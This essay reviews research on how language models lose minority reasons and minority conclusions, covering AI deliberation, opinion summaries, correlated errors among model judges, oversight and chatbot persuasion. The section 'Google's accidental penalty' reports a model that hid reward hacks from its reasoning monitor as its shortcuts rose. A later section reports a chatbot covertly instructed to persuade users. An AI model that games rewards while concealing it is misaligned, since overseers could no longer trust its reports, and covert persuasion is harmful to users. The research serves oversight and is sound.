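The models talked about as well as human deliberators, scoring 2.94 on an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index (0 to 4), compared with 2.98 for the people at Europolis. But they started with about a third of the variety in human assemblies, and their index barely improved, with a 95% interval for the gain that just includes zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on the Fremantle bridge, a concrete local question. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and street begging in Uppsala. Groups that mixed models from different companies started somewhat more varied (about 9.5), but still only half as varied as people.

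In the transcripts, the models acknowledged one another's points and worked out elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Flechtner suggests that overlapping training data or similar post-training could explain this. The study didn't test base models, so it can't show how much preference training contributed.

In a smaller pilot, Flechtner tried to supply the missing variety. He sorted the members of three real assemblies into five clusters according to their views on the considerations. A language model used each cluster's most distinctive views to describe a perspective, and each of the five agents in a group adopted one of these perspectives as its persona. Across 60 discussions, the distance between agents before discussion rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human figure. This was partly because each cluster got one agent regardless of its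 size, so on one topic a cluster of one had as much representation as a cluster of fourteen.

| Change after discussion | Models with personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| Deliberative Reason Index | −0.058 | +0.099 |

The models converged on considerations but not on preferences, and the change in their index was too small to distinguish from zero. The human agreement figures come from the pilot topics, while the human index figure comes from all twelve assemblies.

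People converged on considerations at least as much as the models did, so the difference lies almost entirely in preferences, which changed in people but not in models. This supports a weaker claim than Flechtner's conclusion that the models reversed the human pattern and adjusted their considerations to fit their preferences. If the models had made that adjustment, the index should have risen.

The prompts suggest another explanation for the fixed preferences. Flechtner grouped people by their considerations alone so that the agents would work out their own preferences. But the instructions for writing the personas included stating which policies each perspective would support or oppose, and the agents had to stick to their personas throughout, including in the surveys. Each persona therefore had a position on policy but firm views on only about five considerations, which left most of the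 others free to converge. The pilot still shows that agents can keep their different conclusions while the reasons they endorse grow more alike, a change that a count of final positions would not show.

Personas may be more useful for bringing arguments to people. Fulay and Roy tested a tool that listened to small-group discussions at a student assembly on campus sustainability. It generated personas of absent stakeholders, along with points on which they might disagree. The 19 delegates were mostly committed environmentalists. One persona, the owner of a small local business, objected that the discussion had focused on student activism and ignored the costs to firms like theirs. Two groups then proposed asking an expert panel about the effects on small businesses.

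The delegates said that the tool had raised perspectives they had overlooked, though some of its questions were too general to be useful. The test had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have thought of local businesses without the tool. One delegate worried that such a tool might become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

### Summaries of a thousand opinions

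When thousands of people take part in a consultation, officials may read only a summary, so a view the summary omits has little chance of affecting the decision. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced the DeliberationBank dataset to test how well language models write such summaries. The models represented self-described minority views less well than others. The study also looked for unusual reasons within a single stance, making it one of the few direct tests of what happens to such reasons.

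The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked respondents whether their view differed from most Americans' views. Separately, they used software to look for opinions that differed unusually in meaning from even the most similar ones.

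For the tariff question, they ran this search separately among people with positive, negative and neutral views, so it picked out people who shared a stance with many others but held it for unusual reasons. One respondent, for example, welcomed tariffs because they restarted conversations about race. A trained judge model then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

| Opinions compared with the rest | Shortfall on tariffs | Shortfall on AI |
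|---|---|---|
| Author believes that most Americans disagree | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Unusual content, found by software | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Randomly selected opinions showed almost no shortfall (0.001 to 0.002), so the difference in group size alone doesn't explain the result. Across all ten questions in the benchmark, unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, and all 18 models showed a similar shortfall. A difference of 0.03 is about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale that human raters used to train the judge.

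*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* treats both groups as minorities, but neither consists of people with a minority conclusion. Many respondents who thought most Americans disagreed with them had written something ordinary. One said only that more data was needed to know what the tariffs would do. The two groups hardly overlapped. The figures are therefore some evidence that summaries neglect minority reasons, but we can't tell from them whether minority conclusions fare better or worse.

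The software could also treat an unusual detail as an unusual reason. On the question about AI, for example, it singled out someone who used AI to brew kombucha. The judge model may also be worse at matching unusual opinions to a summary. Its scores correlated with human judgements at only about 0.48, although that was much better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried.

Any short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and rare points are the natural thing to drop. The study included no human-written summaries, so it doesn't show that language models drop rare points more than a human official would.

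### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, gave more weight to dissent. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select a statement. The members then critiqued it, and the system used their critiques to produce a revised version.

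The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also compared the statements' content numerically with what the members had written. They found that successful statements reflected the majority's position but also incorporated dissenting views, and dissenters' critiques clearly influenced the revisions.

This result doesn't contradict the findings from DeliberationBank, because the two systems had different tasks.

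| | DeliberationBank | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions behind each text | Up to 1,000 | About five |
| Opportunity to object | None | Written critiques, followed by a revision |
| Purpose of the text | To summarise what people said | To win the group's endorsement |
| Measure of representation | A judge model scores the summary against each opinion | Numerical comparison of texts, along with members' own ratings |

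A statement that ignores one dissenter in a group of five will lose the endorsement of a fifth of the group, but leaving one person's view out of a summary of 1,000 opinions has no consequence.

The reward model in the Habermas Machine also differs from the ones developers use to train chatbots. It predicts each member's ranking from the opinion that member wrote, instead of pooling everyone's votes into one score. The model therefore has some of the context that would otherwise be hidden, and an explicit voting rule replaces the Borda count that a pooled reward model follows by default.

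The critiques matter more for minority reasons, because they let someone who accepts a statement's conclusion object to its argument, which a vote doesn't. However, the dissenters in the study disagreed with the majority's position, so the influence of their critiques is evidence about minority conclusions. It doesn't show what happened to someone who agreed with the majority for unusual reasons. A system that aims for endorsement might well leave out such a person's argument, because they would probably endorse the statement anyway.

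Flechtner also objects that a high ranking can't show whether the members had taken in one another's reasons or the system had found wording that nobody minded. He proposes measuring the group's reasoning too, with something like the Deliberative Reason Index. But that index falls when people agree for different reasons, so it would be a poor guide to whether minority reasons had survived. A better test would record the reasons in each opinion and critique, then check which appear in the final statement.

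## What each loss means for people overseeing AI

People who oversee an AI system have to notice when its answers may be wrong and predict what it will do in untested cases. When training removes minority conclusions, errors mainly become harder to notice, because no dissenting answers remain. Losing minority reasons mainly makes behaviour harder to predict, because two reasons that support the same verdict in one case can support different verdicts in another.

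### Refusals that fit two reasons

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to handle requests for patients' records, and the assistant has refused every doubtful request so far. It might be protecting privacy, so that nobody sees a record without the patient's permission, or it might be preventing harm to the patient.

| Request | Verdict if the reason is privacy | Verdict if the reason is harm |
|---|---|---|
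| An employer asks for an employee's psychiatric record | Refuse | Refuse |
| A former partner asks for a patient's new address | Refuse | Refuse |
| A newspaper asks about a politician's treatment for alcoholism | Refuse | Refuse |
| The employer asks again with the patient's consent, although the record will probably cost the patient the job | Share | Refuse |
| A curious neighbour asks, without consent, for the date of a routine eye test | Refuse | Share |

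Both reasons predict every refusal like the first three, so an overseer who starts out thinking the two reasons equally likely will still think so after a thousand such refusals. A request with consent is far more informative. If the assistant follows its reason 95% of the time, it is 19 times as likely to refuse that request when its reason is harm as when its reason is privacy. A refusal therefore raises the probability that the reason is harm from 50% to 95%. An overseer who had given harm only a 10% chance, because most people would justify refusals like the first three by privacy, should raise that to 68% after one refusal despite consent and to 98% after two.

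If 90 people in 100 would justify the refusals by privacy and ten by harm, the ten have a minority reason, which leads them to a different prediction about what happens when a patient consents. An overseer who has read only the privacy argument may never think to test that case. Assuming that a model shares the usual human reasons is also risky, since models often match people's verdicts without sharing those reasons.

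Losing a minority conclusion matters less here. If a few annotators thought the clinic should share records freely, knowing this would not help the overseer guess what an assistant that has always refused to share them will do once a patient consents.

Asking the assistant for its reason helps only by suggesting hypotheses, because it may cite privacy when its refusals depend on harm.

### Google's accidental penalty

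Google has published an example of stated reasons changing while conduct did not improve. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

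| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model took more shortcuts.

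In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it doesn't explain the rise in shortcuts. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading.

Preference training could have a similar effect whenever annotators or reward models favour respectable justifications, because it would reward a model for stating them whether or not they affect its verdicts. The clinic's overseer should therefore test a stated reason against a case like the one with consent before relying on it.

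### Five judges and one mistake

Now suppose that five judges, who could be people or models, each check whether an answer is right, and that each judge is correct 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are correct is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

so the majority is correct 94% of the time. If the five share every error, the majority is correct only 80% of the time, and four of the judges add nothing.

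Real judges' errors fall somewhere between unrelated and identical. A simple model has all the judges share one judgement in some fraction of cases and judge independently in the rest. That fraction equals the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones.

| Correlation between errors | Majority is correct | At least one judge dissents when the majority is wrong | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
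|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 22% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

As the correlation rises, the majority's accuracy falls slowly, but the dissent that could warn of its mistakes quickly becomes rare. At a correlation of 0.5, no judge objects in almost four out of five cases where the majority is wrong.

Judges who rely on the same consideration tend to make the same errors, because it misleads them all in the same cases. If all five judges approve the release of a patient's record because the file contains a signed consent form, a forged signature will fool them all. A judge who asks whether the release would hurt the patient might still object. But judges with different reasons may trust the same false document, and judges may also fail together because a question is hard.

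### How often language models fail together

Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

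Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label natural language inference items that 100 people had already labelled. On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent judges:

effective judges = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)

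For nine judges, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. The formula describes how much averaging reduces random variation, so it doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. Kohli measured that directly and found that the majority matched the most common human label on 72% of items, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates reached 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

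Asking the models to reason step by step made them more alike. The correlation rose to 0.456 and the majority's accuracy fell to 69%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. That is plausible, but the study did not compare the reasons the models gave.

In this study, an "error" is a label that differs from the one most of 100 people chose, so some errors may be defensible minority readings. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead compared 32 models with the full spread of human labels on the same kinds of item. Together, the models reproduced that spread only about as accurately as two to four randomly drawn human labels would. This comparison more directly measures missing minority conclusions, and it suggests that a large panel of models is a poor substitute for even a few people.

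Stronger models still tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

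Choosing a checker from another company doesn't help much either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to find which claims pairs of models accepted as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. Two models that each make many errors will often be wrong about the same claims even if their errors are unrelated, so each model's accuracy matters as well as how much the models differ.

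An overseer can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't distinguish their agreement from agreement on the truth.

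A majority vote sometimes discards a correct minority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but this is weaker evidence that the models collectively know the answers than the paper suggests. If the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The stronger finding is that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

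People seem to share fewer errors than models do, although the comparisons are rough. When Kohli simulated ten human annotators from the recorded labels, they were equivalent to between four and six independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the correlation between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other studies.

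None of this shows that preference training causes the correlation between models' mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, and that this trend is stronger among instruction-tuned models. But when Hossain and colleagues applied preference optimisation to three small models, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. Shared training text and similar abilities could explain much of the overlap.

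### What groups of people overlook

Human groups can also miss errors even when their members hold the information needed to correct them. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't, so all three vote guilty. If they pooled what they knew, they would have three exonerating facts and two incriminating ones.

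Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. Only 18% did when the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the members, even though each group as a whole still had all the information.

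A later meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues supports the finding. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports its result: groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* reports that most explanations focus on the tendency to dwell on shared information.

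A vote loses the exonerating facts in the same way it loses minority reasons, although they are not minority reasons in the strict sense, because they count against the verdict their holders gave. Hidden profiles therefore complicate the division between the two losses, because a consideration that only one person knows can expose an error as well as improve a prediction.

Dissent can help a group even if the dissenter is wrong. In *Minority Influence, Divergent Thinking and Detection of Correct Solutions*, Nemeth and Kwan (1987) showed people strings of letters with a word in capitals, such as DOG. They told some participants that most of their group had first noticed the word spelled backwards, GOD, and told others that only one member had. On later strings, participants in the majority condition mostly read backwards too, while those in the minority condition read forwards, backwards and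 in mixed orders, and found more words.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) combined the two lines of research in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, with information about the best candidate's strengths spread among the members. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that initially disagreed did better even if nobody had favoured the right candidate, and better still if someone had. Dissent made the discussions more intense and, to some extent, less biased towards shared information.

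*Minority Influence* (Wood, Lundgren and colleagues, 1994), a meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that minorities most influence the opinions people express privately and their opinions on matters only indirectly related to the minority's message. A public vote after a discussion may therefore understate what a dissenter contributed.

An overseer could try to replace a missing dissenter by telling a model to argue the other side, and a steerable model may be able to do so. Research on people gives some reason to doubt that this would be an adequate replacement. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a real dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than someone playing the part. It is unclear whether the same holds when the dissenter is a language model.

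### Dissents and concurrences

Appellate courts publish dissents and concurrences, so both kinds of minority view remain useful after the vote. A later court can take up a dissent's objection, and lawyers can use a concurrence to predict how its author will vote in a case with different facts.

Suppose the dispute over the psychiatric record reaches a court of five judges. Three rule against releasing it, two because of privacy and one because of harm, while the other two dissent. A majority agrees on the result but not on the reason, so a lower court doesn't know which rule to follow when a patient consents.

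The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Marks v. United States* (1977). Eleven years earlier, in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts*, six justices had agreed that Massachusetts could not ban the novel *Fanny Hill*, but no five of them agreed on why. Three would have protected any book with even slight social value, and the others took broader views of free speech. In *Marks* the Court told lower courts to follow the justices who concurred on the "narrowest grounds", which in *Memoirs* meant those three.

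This works if one reason fits inside another, since a justice who would protect almost every book would also protect one with some social value. It fails for privacy and harm because neither ground is narrower than the other. The privacy judges would release the damaging record if the patient consented, and the harm judge would release the date of the eye test without consent. Lower courts have disagreed about how to apply *Marks* in such cases. The Supreme Court agreed to consider the question in *Hughes v. United States* (2018), then decided the case on other grounds.

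Without a shared reason, people who want to obey the law can't tell what it requires. But publishing only the three-to-two vote would not make the law any clearer. The same uncertainty would arise the first time a patient consented, and nobody would have expected it.

### The price of more reasons

More reasons also give an overseer more to check and more chances to accept a plausible error. If each reason independently has a 10% chance of being flawed, a response with five reasons has a 41% chance of containing at least one flaw. A busy overseer might be better off with one reason and enough time to examine it.

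This is a good objection to asking for long lists, but an overseer who wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to find a reason convincing. The harm explanation is useful because it predicts a refusal where the privacy explanation predicts compliance, and one or two requests with consent can rule it in or out. Reasons that make the same predictions in every case the assistant is likely to meet don't need separate tests. "Privacy" and "confidentiality", for example, would rarely lead to different predictions at the clinic.

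More disagreement also means more work. If the clinic sent every case with a dissent to a human reviewer, five independent judges would refer 67 of every 100 cases, and the majority would be wrong in about six of those. With a correlation of 0.5, the judges would refer 34 cases, and the majority would be wrong in three. The reviewer reads about twelve cases to find each error in both situations, so greater independence increases the total workload but not the work per error found. The extra work may be justified for psychiatric records but not for appointment reminders.

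Adding variety carelessly can make verdicts worse, because a judge may differ from the others only by being less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of judges roughly doubled, from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the panel of three scored 68.0%.

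Choosing judges whose errors differ works better than adding more judges. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared six arrangements of fact-checking models and found that a second stage helped most, by 10 percentage points, where its errors were least like those of the judge it replaced, and by only 3 points where they were most alike. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, which increased their measure of diversity by 25–56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. Finding such swaps requires items with trusted answers, so people still have to supply some of the judgements.

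## What each loss means for persuasion

Suppose a chatbot always recommends abolishing library fines and always gives the poverty argument. A resident who has already heard and rejected that argument probably won't change their mind, although the price argument might have worked. The chatbot's users may also have no answer ready when a neighbour defends the fines. Losing minority reasons should limit who can be persuaded of a conclusion, and losing minority conclusions should leave people less prepared for the other side. Psychologists have studied versions of both problems for decades, and experiments with chatbots now add some evidence.

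### New arguments and familiar ones

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive-arguments theory in the 1970s to explain why people often hold more extreme opinions after a group discussion. According to the theory, a person's opinion reflects the balance of the arguments they know for and against. Discussion shifts that balance when a listener hears an argument they hadn't considered and finds it valid. If most of the group leans one way, most of the new arguments will favour that side, so the group moves further in the same direction.

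How many people an argument moves then depends on how many have yet to hear it and how many of those would accept it. Here is an invented case:

| | Poverty argument | Price argument |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who haven't heard it | 20% | 90% |
| Share of those who would accept it | 70% | 30% |
| Residents it moves | 14% | 27% |

The price argument persuades nearly twice as many residents, although a much smaller share of those who hear it would accept it. It would still persuade more residents as long as more than about 16% of those who hear it accepted it.

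Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested how novelty affects persuasion, using arguments about choice dilemmas, which are short stories that ask how big a risk a character should take. People rated arguments that were both valid and novel as more persuasive than those that were valid but obvious, or novel but weak. When people then read sets of valid arguments, their attitudes moved in the direction that the novel ones favoured. Minority reasons are often new to the listener, so the result suggests they can be valuable, but only if the listener finds them sound. However, readers have less at stake in a story about a stranger's gamble than in a political question.

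Not every later test has found the same result. In *Silent minority* (2017), participants chatted online with people secretly working for the researchers, who raised either new points or points the participant had just read. The new points were no more persuasive than the familiar ones. Attitudes became more extreme only among participants who were in the minority and had heard familiar points.

A rival explanation is that people shift their opinions partly to compare well with the rest of the group. Burnstein and Vinokur respond to a version of it in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*. When a group is split into two camps of similar size, the camps should move apart if comparison drives the shifts, but closer together if arguments do, because each camp can offer arguments that the other lacks. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*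 reports two experiments, with 455 students, in which the camps moved much closer together. They moved less on more popular topics, perhaps because the students had already heard most of the arguments.

### Defending a conclusion with the opponents' values

Moral reframing means defending a conclusion with values its opponents hold. It provides the most direct evidence of what a minority reason is worth, because the reason changes while the conclusion stays the same.

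Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer first showed that people seldom appeal to the other side's values unprompted. They asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance of winning $50 if it worked. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty, while 74% appealed to liberal ones such as fairness. When conservatives wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, 8% appealed to liberal values and 70% to conservative ones. An appeal to loyalty is therefore a minority reason for supporting same-sex marriage, even among supporters trying to persuade the other side.

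Feinberg and Willer then gave people ready-made articles of a few hundred words and measured support on five-point scales:

| Conclusion defended | Article | Compared with | Readers | Extra support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people spread disease | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.38 |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Fairness | Conservatives | 0.58 |
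| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty, as above | An article about skiing | Conservatives | 0.52 |
| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | An article about neckties | Liberals | 0.42 |

On same-sex marriage, the article that gave the common reason, fairness, had no detectable effect on conservatives compared with the article about skiing, but the rare reason did persuade them.

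The estimates for conservatives describe readers one standard deviation more conservative than the average participant, who was fairly liberal. On a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, these readers were at about 4.7 in the health care study and 4.9 in the marriage study, so the results don't show that reframing moves committed conservatives.

In another experiment, an article that defended military spending as a route out of poverty raised liberals' support by about half a point compared with one about loyalty and authority. Liberals' view that the military promotes fairness explained the shift. Once the researchers accounted for that view, how original liberals found the argument didn't help explain it. An unusual reason may therefore persuade because it fits the listener's values, and its novelty may add little.

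The same approach can reduce support for a candidate. In *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates*, conservatives who read loyalty-based criticism of Donald Trump supported him less than those who read fairness-based criticism.

Attempts to repeat this kind of result have had mixed success, especially on the environment. In *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) repeated a 2016 experiment, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In both of their studies, appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes*, Cavdar, Tepe and colleagues (2025) studied 699 Turkish speakers and found that an appeal to sanctity moved conservatives, but an appeal to care had no significant effect.

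One reason for the failures may be that researchers guess people's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on climate change with 3,455 people. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched each person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong guess backfired among moderates and conservatives.

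A common reason can reach a large audience, and models already appeal to care far more often than people do. Minority reasons matter most for people with other priorities, but a speaker has to know who those people are. A model that gave each user a randomly chosen minority reason could be less persuasive than one that always gave the common reason.

A conversation gives the speaker a chance to find out which moral values the listener holds. In the field experiment *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation*, 52 canvassers for Planned Parenthood listened for the moral values of 1,034 voters and tailored their appeals to them. The conversations greatly increased voters' interest in taking action, and there was some evidence that they changed views on abortion policy. Listening may account for part of the effect, since people may respond well to a canvasser who takes an interest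 in them.

Matching also works beyond morality. Across more than 700 experiments that fitted messages to people's motives, including their values and personality, the average correlation between matching and persuasion was about 0.2, a modest effect. The effect was largest when matched messages were compared with messages that conflicted with people's motives.

### Meeting the other side for the first time

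William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one later. Similarly, someone who has met a weak version of an opposing argument should be better able to resist a strong one. The weak version usually comes with a rebuttal. For example, a supporter of abolishing library fines might read that some people worry about late books, but that reminders bring most of the books back. When a neighbour later argues that poor families lose most when books stay out, the supporter already has the start of a reply.

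*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which applies inoculation theory to AI literacy, reports that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found robust effects in many settings. The meta-analysis also found "umbrella protection", meaning that people resisted even counterarguments the inoculation hadn't covered. If this holds for chatbots, a model wouldn't need to present every argument for a minority conclusion to prepare its users. A brief, fair mention of one or two might be enough.

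By this logic, users of a model that never mentions a minority conclusion get no such practice. Inoculation experiments support this inference, but they compare people who received a prepared message with people who didn't, rather than users of one-sided and varied chatbots. Many users will also have met the opposing view elsewhere.

A model that presents both sides at full strength doesn't inoculate users either. It may persuade some of them of the minority conclusion, which is good if that conclusion is right. Inoculation makes a belief harder to change whether or not it is true, so it's a poor goal for a model meant to help people think.

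The best recent estimate of protection against AI persuasion comes from a simpler intervention, a brief warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade and that chatbots may present information selectively. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot instructed to change their views on political topics. Some saw the warning, which reduced belief change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%) and didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. It contained no arguments from either side, so people can become more resistant without encountering the minority conclusion. The result doesn't show whether they were better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

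### AI against debaters and canvassers

Chatbots can change minds on contested subjects. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat of about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system.

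| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a neutral chat.

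The AI systems seem to have won by giving more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with only 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

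Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance that one of them suits the listener. Only the last depends on having different reasons. If each reason appeals to a random 20% of listeners, at least one of five unrelated reasons will appeal to 67% of them. But 37 claims could all be facts about poor families that support a single reason. The study counted claims, not reasons, and its data can't distinguish between the three explanations.

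Other results count against the idea that fit is essential. AI's lead was statistically significant on all ten issues and in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by traits such as demographics, politics and psychology. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. These are the persuaders' own accounts, and a canvasser who tries to appeal to a listener's values may misjudge them. Still, the results show no sign that today's models have too narrow a range of arguments to reach some kinds of people. The researchers had instructed the models to provide a lot of information, so the results are weaker evidence about the short answers that users get by default.

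*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that adding arguments makes a source seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. Seeming intent on persuading could put people off, although it evidently doesn't cancel the benefit of information in a paid conversation.

People who use a language model to choose the most persuasive arguments might also miss unusual ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that when models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, they gave less weight than people did to novelty and emotional engagement, and favoured arguments that stayed close to the topic and signalled credibility.

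### Eight weeks of passing remarks

People rarely debate politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes unless they are paid to. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

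| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical length of the relevant text | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The chatbot seldom made the covert arguments. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect on opinions. Among participants who received an argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most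 openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further.

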